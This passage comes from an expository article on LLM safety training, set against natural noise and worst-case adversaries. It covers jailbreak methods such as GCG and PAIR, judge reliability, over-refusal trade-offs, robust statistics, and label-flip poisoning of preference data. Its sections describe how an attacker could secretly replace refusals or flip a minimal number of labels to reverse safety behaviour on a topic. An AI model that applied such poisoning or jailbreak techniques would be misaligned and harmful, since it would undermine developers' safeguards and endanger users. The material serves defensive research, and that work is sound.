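# Should language model safety training target natural input noise or worst-case adversaries?

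## What safety training can aim at: ordinary noise or deliberate attack

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Before release, developers usually put the model through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The model has to keep doing this when the wording of a request changes. Some changes are natural input noise, which is accidental variation that isn't meant to change what the model does, such as misspellings, missing punctuation, stray spaces and informal writing. Other changes come from a worst-case adversary, someone who searches an allowed set of inputs for one that makes the model fail, for example by altering a harmful request until the model answers it. Developers can train for either, but it is not obvious that training for one helps with the other.

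Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, make a similar distinction for AI risk in general between misuse, where the user is an adversary, and mistakes, where a system causes harm without knowing it. They expect standard engineering practice such as testing to cut the risk drastically when there is no adversary. They include safety training among the defenses against misuse, but add that it would have to resist deliberate attempts to get around it.

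Ordinary input noise is still a problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, lost about as much performance under word-level changes to its prompts as models with downloadable weights. The test measured task performance, so it gives no direct evidence about refusals. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) treats stability under random, meaning-preserving changes as a goal in its own right.

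### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example prompts and responses to imitate. The developer mixes ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, and training raises the probability of each token in the target response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that a mix with about 5 per cent refusal pairs is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts.

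The ordinary examples matter as much as the refusals. One experiment in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tuned six models only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, using roughly 700 prompts in each of five categories. The models then refused 93 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts, but also between 18.6 and 99.2 per cent of harmless ones.

Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. For o3, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, so a response that scores 0 for safety earns no reward however helpful it is. A third method, preference optimisation, trains on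 pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

### Jailbreaks, success rates and judges

A jailbreak is a change to a harmful prompt, or to the receiving system's settings, intended to make a model comply where it should refuse. Two automated methods recur throughout this literature. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which searches for a suffix to append to the request using the model's gradients (the direction in which each token would have to change to make compliance more likely). PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly based on the target's replies.

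Researchers score such methods by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within its budget. The rate depends heavily on that budget. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, takes one fixed response per test case and reports the fraction that exhibit the harmful behaviour. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes a rate averaged over N attempts at each goal from a rate that counts the goal as reached if any of the N attempts succeeds.

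The second kind of rate can be far higher with no cleverness on the attacker's part. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and drew 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting. Counting any success, they got a rate of 83 per cent. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent for the same prompts and model with a single response each. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of that gap probably comes from the counting. (Some of the 160 requests were barely harmful to begin with, which inflates both numbers.)

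Because people can't read every response, an automated judge, usually another language model, decides which ones are harmful. Mazeika and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on about 93 per cent of their validation set. Later audits have found judges less reliable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked judges against 596 human-labelled responses from the same benchmark. A purpose-built classifier caught 97 per cent of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6 and 65 per cent of the harmful responses.

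*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels and found that four automated judges were only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard to judge because it included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. Even so, judge errors distorted the ranking of attacks in one comparison. An attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a prompt appeared to be the strongest of those tested, but it was the weakest after correction for the judge's false alarms.

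The arithmetic behind such distortions is short. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers really do break half the time, with a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, one system scores 60 per cent and the other 46.

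The companion measure is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A common test is XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, put both measures side by side for three training methods. These are their results, in per cent, for Google's Gemma-2-9B, with attack success on two different collections of jailbreak prompts:

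| Safety training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |

The last two methods score nearly the same on StrongREJECT but 35 points apart on WildJailbreak. The method that resists attack better also refuses almost a third of the harmless prompts.

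### Average-case and worst-case risk

Training for noise and training for attack are both meant to reduce failures over a set of changed prompts, but they combine those failures differently. Let x be a prompt and y the right behaviour, either refusing or answering. Let δ be a perturbation, a change that leaves the request recognisable, and let x + δ be the changed prompt. The loss ℓ is 1 if the model f fails and 0 if it behaves correctly.

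Average-case risk is the expected failure rate when chance picks the perturbation, from a stated distribution r:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

Worst-case risk is the failure rate when an adversary picks the most damaging perturbation for each prompt, from an allowed set Δ:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

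Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out both definitions in this form and tested their methods on image classifiers. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) states the average-case idea as the probability that, under a randomly drawn perturbation, some wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one. Both formulas average over prompts, but the perturbation is random in the average case and chosen by an opponent in the worst case. Adversarial training is the attempt to minimise the worst-case quantity.

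For any single prompt, the average of a list of losses cannot exceed the largest loss on the list. So if every perturbation that r can produce lies inside Δ, then

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)\le R_{\text{worst}}(f).$$

A model that withstands every perturbation in a set also withstands random ones from that set. The reverse does not hold, and a model can be far more robust to random perturbations than to worst-case ones.

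Suppose a harmful request has 10,000 allowed variants, and the model wrongly complies with 10 of them. If the variant is picked uniformly at random, the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who can search all 10,000 succeeds every time. If further training repairs nine of the ten failures, the average-case failure rate falls to 0.01 per cent, and the attacker still succeeds every time.

Models with the same average-case risk can also have very different worst-case risks. If every request has 10,000 variants, one model might fail on 10 variants of each request, while another might fail on all the variants of one request in a thousand and never on the rest. Both have an average-case risk of 0.1 per cent, but the first has a worst-case risk of 100 per cent and the second 0.1 per cent. The first is therefore much more useful to an attacker who wants a particular answer.

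There is some direct evidence that deliberately chosen perturbations do more harm than random ones. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared token swaps selected by a gradient-based attack with random swaps at the same positions, on six model checkpoints and at two rates of alteration. In every case, the selected swaps damaged the models' text prediction more and shifted their output further. However, the experiment did not measure refusals, and its most detailed analysis was of GPT-2, a very old model.

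The inequality is guaranteed only if Δ, the set the adversary can search, covers the noise in real prompts. If a fraction q of that noise falls outside Δ, the model might fail on all of it, so average-case risk is only guaranteed to be at most worst-case risk plus q. For example, if Δ contains only suffixes added to an otherwise unchanged request, it excludes typos inside the request. For those typos q is 1 and the bound gives no information, so a model could resist every suffix in Δ and still fail on misspelled requests.

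Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may refuse an elaborate optimised prompt but comply when the same request is reworded in the past tense or translated into another language. They attribute this to training data that covers too little of natural language.

Worst-case risk also can't be computed for realistic prompts, because there are too many variants to try. Researchers instead run the attacks they have. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that for image classifiers, known attacks give only an upper bound on true robustness, since someone may yet discover a stronger attack. Similarly, an attack success rate on a given set of requests is a lower bound on worst-case risk, provided the attack stays within the allowed set and the judge classifies responses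 correctly. A judge that raises false alarms can push the measured rate above the true one.

### Perturbed prompts and corrupted training data

Everything so far concerns the prompts people type into a model whose parameters are fixed. Corruption can also enter earlier, through the training data, and then it changes the parameters.

Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuning set held 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them from a safety dataset. Someone who secretly replaced 200 refusals in such a set with compliant answers would corrupt 1 per cent of it, and the resulting model might misbehave on correctly spelled, unaltered requests. Researchers in robust statistics study this problem using contamination models, which are assumptions about how much of a dataset may be corrupted, by whom and with what knowledge. A training method that tolerates 1 per cent of bad examples won't necessarily produce a model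 that can handle a prompt with 1 per cent of its characters wrong.

Noise training adds misspelled prompts to the training set but pairs each with the correct response, so the model still learns the right behaviour. The deliberate misspellings can make it look like a mixture of ordinary noise and deliberate attack.

### Why safety differs from image classification

The mathematics above was developed for image classifiers, where the set of allowed changes is small and the right answer is clear. In a standard test on small colour photographs, an attacker may shift each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after that change, and the classifier is robust if it still labels the picture correctly.

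Jailbreaking does not fit that description well. Mazeika and colleagues note that the attacker need not preserve the meaning of an original input or stay close to one, and can use any prompt that draws out the harmful text. Hu and colleagues accordingly define the goal as output safety, which means that the model should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt, and that prompts matter mainly as triggers.

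Labeling a prompt as harmful or harmless is also less stable than labeling an image "cat". Yuan and colleagues show that o3 fully answered a technical question but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. A model that guesses at the user's intent will treat those two prompts differently, which was one of their reasons for grading what the model writes.

If the allowed set were every possible prompt, it would include prompts with typos, so a model that never produced harmful output would be safe against both noise and attack. But no training run can cover that set, and a model that refused every prompt would meet the goal perfectly. So the older requirement, that a model should respond correctly even after a small change to the prompt, still applies, most clearly to harmless requests. For example, a badly spelled question about cleaning an oven should get the same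 answer as a well-spelled one.

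## Contamination models and breakdown points in robust statistics

Robust statistics, a field that dates from the 1960s, offers exact ways to state how much damage a given share of corrupted data can do. It applies most directly to the examples a developer trains a language model on, and more loosely to the prompts that users type later.

### How much power the adversary has

In a contamination model, an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of good data drawn independently from some distribution X. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes several versions, which differ in what the adversary can change and when.

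The mildest is Huber contamination, in which the data come from a mixture

$$P=(1-\varepsilon)X+\varepsilon N$$

and the adversary chooses N. The adversary may know X and the learner's method, but can only add bad points and has no say over which good points turn up. Accidental errors that strike every example with equal chance are the special case in which nobody chose N, so a guarantee against Huber contamination also covers accidents of this kind at the same rate.

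In total-variation contamination, the adversary can also remove good data. They can replace X with any distribution Y that changes the probability of every event by at most ε. If 1 per cent of a dataset concerns one topic, an adversary with ε = 0.01 can remove that topic entirely. Like Huber's adversary, this one is oblivious, meaning they must choose Y before the data are drawn.

In the strong contamination model, an adversary inspects all n data points and then replaces up to εn of them with anything. Researchers call this adversary adaptive. Such an adversary could read a whole safety dataset before choosing which refusals to replace.

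### Breakdown point and influence function

Suppose someone measures the same quantity ten times and gets 10 every time. If an adversary replaces one reading with 1,000, the mean jumps to 109 and the median stays at 10. If the adversary uses 1,000,000 instead, the mean jumps to 100,009 and the median is still 10.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest corrupted fraction of the data that can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the mean of n readings it is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. For the median it is one half. If an adversary replaces five of ten readings with 1,000 and the largest remaining reading is 10, the median becomes 505, and a larger replacement value would raise it further without limit. The trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging, has a breakdown point equal to that share. No reasonable estimator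 can have a breakdown point above one half, because a corrupted majority could look just like good data.

The influence function measures sensitivity to a tiny amount of contamination. Let T(F) be the value that the estimator T gives for a distribution F, and let Pₓ be the distribution that always produces the value x. Then

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon P_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

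The influence function of the mean is x minus the true mean, so a more extreme value always shifts the estimate further. For the median of a standard bell curve, it is about 1.25 in either direction, however extreme x is.

An estimate that has not broken down can still be wrong. Diakonikolas and Kane show that when estimating the centre of a bell curve of known width, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than some constant times ε, no matter how much data it has. If two bell curves have centres about ε apart, an adversary can add different noise to each so that the two mixtures are identical, and the data then can't show which curve was the real one. A developer whose supplier corrupts 1 per cent of all examples therefore can't fix the problem by buying more from the same supplier.

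### Why the median fails in high dimensions

The median works well for single numbers, but a language model represents each example as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The obvious extension is to take the median of each coordinate separately. If a fraction ε of the data is contaminated, each median can be off by order ε, and if all d of them are off, the total distance from the true mean is of order ε√d. With 1 per cent contamination and 10,000 coordinates, this distance is about 1, ignoring constants, which is as large as the natural spread of the data along any one coordinate.

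Deleting outliers one by one doesn't protect the mean in high dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical point from a standard normal distribution lies about 100 units from the mean. An adversary can put 1 per cent of the data at that distance, all in one direction, and none of those points will look unusual on its own. Together they shift the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit.

However, the corrupted points add roughly 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the variance along the direction in which they lie, while the good data contribute about 1. In general, an ε fraction of points that shifts the mean by an amount s adds at least about s²/ε to the variance in that direction. A method called filtering uses this by computing the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is about what good data would produce, the ordinary mean is close to the true mean and the algorithm returns it. If the variance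 is too large, the algorithm removes or downweights the points furthest out along that direction, and repeats.

Two groups published the first fast algorithms of this general kind in 2016. For data with known spread and tails no heavier than a bell curve's, such algorithms achieve an error of order ε√log(1/ε) in any dimension. In the example above, that is about 0.02, compared with about 1 for the coordinate-wise median, again ignoring constants. An older estimator, the Tukey median, achieves an error of order ε, but computing it exactly is intractable in general.

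Filtering needs assumptions about what good data look like, and it always removes some good points along with the bad. Diakonikolas and Kane guarantee only that it removes more bad points than good ones. A filter may discard good examples on a rare topic or in an unusual dialect if they lie far from the rest of the data in one direction.

### Whether seeing the data helps the adversary

An adaptive adversary is at least as powerful as an oblivious one. If it is much more powerful, a developer gains something by keeping training data secret.

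*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which an adversary gains a great deal from seeing the data before corrupting it. An algorithm counts the heads in 100,000 fair coin tosses and outputs "yes" if the count is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can make the coin slightly unfair, but the chance of a "yes" stays at about one in a hundred. An adaptive adversary sees the count and can get either answer by changing at most 50 tosses, 0.05 per cent of the data.

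The algorithm is unusual, and a small change fixes it. The developer collects many more tosses than the algorithm needs and runs it on a random subset, so the adversary doesn't know which tosses will count. Blanc and colleagues proved that this subsampling works for every algorithm when the adversary can only add points. They also proved that, under nearly any type of corruption, algorithms that use only approximate averages of the data don't need subsampling. They conjectured that subsampling works in general.

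Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, a paper that first appeared in 2024, proved the general result. Take any algorithm that uses n data points and copes with an oblivious adversary. Draw m points instead, let the adaptive adversary corrupt them, and run the algorithm on n of them picked at random. The chance of any given outcome then differs from the oblivious case by at most τ, provided that m is of order

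$$\frac{n^4(\ln k)^2}{\tau^4},$$

where k is the number of values to which the adversary can change any one data point, counting the original. For a label with two possible values k is 2, so that factor hardly matters. The n⁴ does. An algorithm that needs 1,000 points would need on the order of 10¹² by this formula, before the division by τ⁴. The formula is an upper bound and the real cost may be far lower, but Blanc and Valiant also show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable. Their example is the task of estimating how many values a uniform distribution covers, out of M possible ones. With an oblivious adversary who deletes data it takes roughly √M samples, and with an adaptive one roughly M.

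The theorem also requires k to be finite. Lechner, Bie and Kamath constructed a learning problem over an infinite domain that can be solved when an oblivious adversary adds points, but that no sample size is large enough to solve when an adaptive adversary adds them (*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, 2025). They call the problem somewhat contrived.

A more natural gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries appears in robust mean testing, where the task is to decide whether the mean of a d-dimensional bell curve is zero or at least α away from zero. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, calculated how many samples the test needs against each adversary. When d is very large relative to the other quantities, the number is of order dε³/α⁴ against an oblivious adversary and dε²/α⁴ against an adaptive one,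 up to logarithmic factors. With 1 per cent contamination (ε = 0.01), the test therefore needs roughly 100 times as many samples against the adaptive adversary. There is no such gap for estimating the mean. Even for testing, the gap seems to disappear among algorithms that run in a reasonable time, although the evidence covers a broad class of these algorithms rather than all of them.

Canonne and colleagues suggest that secrecy could partly defend against poisoned training data wherever a gap exists. Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that secrecy helps little. For a developer with a lot of data and practical algorithms, their conclusion seems safer to rely on.

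An oblivious adversary, who has never seen the dataset, can still do harm by deciding in advance to corrupt every example on a chosen topic. The theorem equates two kinds of deliberate attack, neither of which resembles random error.

### Corrupted preference labels

The simplest way to corrupt a comparison used in preference optimisation is to swap which response is labelled as better. An annotator can do this by accident or on purpose.

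Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 comparisons, of which 100 concern one dangerous topic, and all 100 correctly prefer a refusal. If annotators mislabel 10 per cent of comparisons at random, about 10 of the 100 will be wrong, and the chance that most of them will be wrong is below 10⁻²³. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can reverse the majority with 51 flips, or 0.051 per cent of the dataset. If honest annotators had already split 70 to 30, 21 flips would be enough. The breakdown point of a majority vote is still one half, but that means half of the comparisons on the topic, which make up 0.1 per cent of the dataset.

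A model generalises across topics, including from the other 99,900 comparisons, so 51 flips might change its behaviour less than the count suggests, or might affect neighbouring topics as well. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) found in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that an attacker can save the most flips when the reward model, which scores responses, uses few features relative to the number of comparisons.

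Most work on robust preference learning modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the model being trained to compute a probability p that the labelled winner is the better response, and the loss for each comparison is −log p. A wrong label therefore pulls the model towards the worse response.

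In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) used influence functions to examine how much a flipped comparison affects the trained model as the quality gap between its two responses grows. In ordinary DPO and three of the four modified versions they examined, the influence levels off above zero. In the fourth, it has no upper limit. Their own version, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each comparison's effect on training by p^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the label and γ is a setting they usually fix at 2. A label that the model finds very implausible therefore has almost no effect.

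Hölder-DPO was tested on labels flipped at random. In one test, 40 per cent of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset were flipped. A judge model preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's responses to the dataset's own preferred responses 63 per cent of the time when the model was trained with Hölder-DPO, and 58 per cent when it was trained with ordinary DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65 and 60 per cent. The method can also estimate the share of bad labels, but not reliably. In a film-review task with 40 per cent of labels flipped, its estimate was 24 per cent, although 93 per cent of the comparisons it flagged were mislabelled.

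Random flips partly cancel out, since they favour no particular kind of response. Structured flips, which depend on the content, push the model in a consistent wrong direction. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated these by computing a flip score for each comparison from features such as the length of the responses, and flipping those that scored above a threshold. Their method, FA-DPO, learns to predict the probability e that a given label is wrong, and replaces p in the loss with

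$$(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p).$$

If e is above one half, training treats the labelled loser as the winner. The baselines, including cDPO and rDPO, assume the same error rate for every label. The table shows the percentage of uncorrupted test comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, that a 1-billion-parameter model ranked correctly after training. Guessing would score 50.

| Method | Assumed flips | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
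| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | None | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| cDPO | Same rate for every label | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
| rDPO | Same rate for every label | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | Rate depends on content | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

At 40 per cent, the methods built for uniform random flips perform close to chance. On a second dataset, with a clearer gap between good and bad responses, DPO fell from 98.9 to 58.6 per cent, while FA-DPO fell only from 99.6 to 98.8. The quality of the models' responses did not always fall as much as their ranking accuracy. On UltraFeedback, DPO's ranking accuracy fell sharply, but its win rate against its starting model fell only from 67 to 64 per cent.

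The comparison favours FA-DPO in one respect, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a simple statistical rule and their method estimates flips with a rule of the same form. The match was imperfect because they limited the method to length features, but an adversary who flips labels by topic has no reason to leave a pattern in the lengths.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) assume less about which labels are corrupted and more about how many. Their method, R³M, gives every comparison its own correction term and penalises the total size of the corrections, so most stay at zero and the rest mark likely errors. They prove that the learned reward approaches the true one as the dataset grows, provided the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If an adversary corrupts a fixed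 percentage of the labels, the guarantee allows an error that more data won't remove.

Tests of R³M in simulated robot control flipped the labels of the comparisons with the largest true difference in quality. With about 6 per cent of labels flipped, a robot trained on the standard reward model still earned 94 per cent of what it would have earned with the true reward, and one trained with R³M earned 90 per cent. With about a quarter flipped, the two fell to 9 and 21 per cent. R³M did better than the standard model in nearly every other test, but neither method was usable when a quarter of the labels were flipped in this targeted way.

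The methods also give different estimates of how much real data is corrupted. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a widely used preference dataset, R³M marked 1.2 per cent of the comparisons as outliers, while Fujisawa and colleagues estimated about 25 per cent. Both figures depend on settings that the researchers chose. The definition of an outlier also matters for safety. Fujisawa and colleagues found that many of the comparisons their method removed involved requests that a model should refuse, where both responses gave information and annotators ranked them inconsistently. Removing these comparisons improved the models' win rates, but it also removed training data on the requests that safety training is meant to address.

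Targeted flips can defeat this kind of cleaning more directly. Hölder-DPO relies on a model trained mostly on correct labels assigning low probability to wrong ones. In the example above, 51 of the 100 labels on the dangerous topic are wrong, so a method that follows the majority could treat the 49 correct labels as outliers.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defense that doesn't require identifying which labels are wrong. In a simplified class of models, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how different the two responses are, so the developer can calculate it before training. They assume that the adversary flips at most K labels, and they delete the K comparisons whose flips would do the most damage, whether or not those labels were actually flipped. They prove an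 upper limit on the combined error from losing that data and from any flipped labels that remain.

They tested trimmed DPO on 160,000 comparisons with 30 per cent of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured divergence from a model trained on clean data, so lower scores are better. When the adversary flipped the most damaging comparisons, ordinary DPO scored 0.155 and the trimmed version 0.018. This test favoured trimming because the attack flipped the same comparisons that trimming discards. Against an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen target, adding trimming to a penalty on large changes cut the divergence by only 9 per cent, from 0.130 to 0.118.

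The developer also has to guess K. The guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, and the defence discards good data if it is too high. In tests on three datasets, the defence could do more harm than the attack itself when the attack was small. None of these preference-learning experiments measured refusals, so they bear only indirectly on safety training.

### Where the analogy with prompts fails

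These ideas apply only partly to the prompts of a finished model, with ordinary requests as the good data and jailbreaks as the contamination. Anyone who claims that a model is robust should state what share of prompts an adversary controls, what they can change and what they know, as one would when defining a contamination model. But robust statistics mostly succeeds by ignoring the outliers, which a deployed model can't do.

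Diakonikolas and Kane explain that robust estimation aims to fit only the uncorrupted data. An estimator can therefore succeed by disregarding the 1 per cent of readings that are corrupted, but a language model has to respond to every corrupted prompt, and a wrong response to any of them is a failure. The closest equivalent to discarding outliers would be to refuse all unusual prompts, which would stop some attacks but also turn away people who spell badly, write in a dialect or ask about something rare. Bukharin and colleagues point out a similar limit in their own method. Treating an irregular part of the data as outliers improves learning on the rest of the data, but not on that part.

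Robust estimators also depend on having enough good data points to outweigh the bad ones. A model answers each prompt separately, so the thousands of ordinary requests it handled that day do nothing to correct its answer to a jailbreak. A developer can instead take a majority vote over the model's answers to many altered copies of one prompt, which withstands the attack until about half the copies fail. A corrupted training set can also change a model's answers to everyone, whereas a jailbreak changes the answer in one conversation, unless the attacker shares the jailbreak.

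Attackers can cause most of the harm even when they send a small share of the requests. Suppose a model receives a million requests. Ordinary users send 10,000 harmful ones, and the model wrongly answers 1 per cent of these, or 100, because of accidental quirks in their wording. Attackers send 1,000 requests and succeed with half of them, or 500. The attackers therefore account for five-sixths of the harmful answers, although they send only 0.1 per cent of the requests.

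If every failure counts the same, attackers who send a fraction ε of the prompts can add at most ε to the overall failure rate, or 0.1 per cent in this example. But some failures do far more damage than others, and attackers will look for the worst. A few very harmful failures can dominate the average harm per request, just as the value of 1,000 outweighed the other nine readings combined in the mean. A statistician who suspected a faulty instrument could switch to the median. It would be a mistake to do the same for harm, because the extreme value is a real event and often the one that safety training was meant to prevent.

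## Why random and worst-case perturbations differ in high dimensions

Average-case risk can be far lower than worst-case risk, and for image classifiers we can estimate the gap from geometry. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with d = 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, one per label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. A perturbation changes the label if it moves the point across a boundary. The perturbation's length is the straight-line distance it moves the point.

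### The square-root-of-d gap

The simplest case is a flat boundary. A linear classifier with two labels computes g(x) = w·x + b and picks a label by the sign of the result. The shortest way across the boundary runs along w, at right angles to the boundary, and its length is

$$\rho=\frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|}.$$

Now let chance pick the direction. Let v be a random direction of length 1, and let u = w/‖w‖ be the worst direction. Moving a distance t along v shifts the point by only t(u·v) in the direction that matters, so to reach the boundary it has to travel

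$$t=\frac{\rho}{|u\cdot v|}.$$

The squared coordinates of the random unit vector v add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The same is true of the squared component of v along the worst-case direction u, so |u·v| is typically about 1/√d. A random perturbation therefore has to be about √d times as long as the worst one, which for d = 3,072 is a factor of about 55. This factor is only a typical scale, since half of all random directions need more than about 82 times the shortest distance, and one in ten needs more than 440 times.

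*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gave the √d factor for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to curved boundaries and to attackers with a limited choice of directions. In what they call the semi-random case, chance picks a subspace of m dimensions and the attacker finds the shortest successful perturbation inside it. Only the part of u that lies in the subspace helps, and its squared length averages m/d. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length

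$$\rho\,\sqrt{d/m}.$$

If the attacker controls all d dimensions (m = d), this is the ordinary worst case, and if m = 1, it is random noise. An attacker who controls only 1 per cent of the dimensions, or about 31 of the 3,072, needs a perturbation 10 times longer than the worst one. Fawzi and his co-authors built a perturbation using only combinations of shifted and resized copies of three printed words, which gave them about one dimension for every 228 in the image. The pattern was too faint to see, but it still changed a network's label.

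A random perturbation travels a long way before it reaches the boundary, and the boundary may bend in the meantime. If it were a sphere of radius ρ centred on the image, every direction would reach it at distance ρ and noise would do as much damage as an attack. The proof for curved boundaries therefore limits the curvature κ, defined as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply bent point. The condition is

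$$\kappa\rho\le\frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where ρ is the distance to the boundary with a given competing label and ζ is a factor above 1 that approaches 1 as m grows. If every nearby boundary meets the condition, the √(d/m) rule holds up to constant factors. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the radius has to be more than 15,000 times ρ. The rule may also hold for boundaries that fail this strict test.

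Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ directly in trained networks, so they tested the rule instead. They searched random subspaces with a hundredth to a quarter of the dimensions, using four image networks and 1,000 images for each. The average distance to the boundary was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distance.

Measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) suggest that treating the boundary as flat is more accurate for random noise than for an adversarial search. Near 50 test images, the boundary curved more within subspaces that an attack had found than within random ones, and adversarial training flattened it. The boundary also stayed close to an image across a subspace of dozens of perpendicular directions, which is evidence against an older idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets.

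### How often noise finds an error

A tester usually fixes the size of the noise and counts failures. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that if a perturbation is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius kρ, its chance of crossing a flat boundary is at most

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

With d = 3,072 and k = 10, that is about one in ten million.

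They then tested trained networks. For each image whose label an attack could change, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at several sizes, measured as multiples of the smallest successful attack. The noise columns give the percentage of these images on which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the label.

| Test images | Dimensions | Attack succeeds (%) | Noise up to 2× (%) | Noise up to 5× (%) | Noise up to 10× (%) |
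| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90.0 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2 | not tested | not tested | 2.5 |

The ImageNet network was the easiest to fool with an adversarial attack and the hardest to fool with random noise. But noise succeeded more often than the formula allows. On CIFAR-10, if the boundary were flat, 2,000 random perturbations at ten times the distance the attack found would have at most a 0.02 per cent chance of producing even one success on a given image, yet at least one succeeded on 41 per cent of images. The boundary may be curved, or the attack may have missed shorter perturbations. If the true distance were half of what the attack found, the limit would rise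 to about 1 per cent per try, enough to make at least one success likely in 2,000 tries.

### What errors in noise reveal about the nearest error

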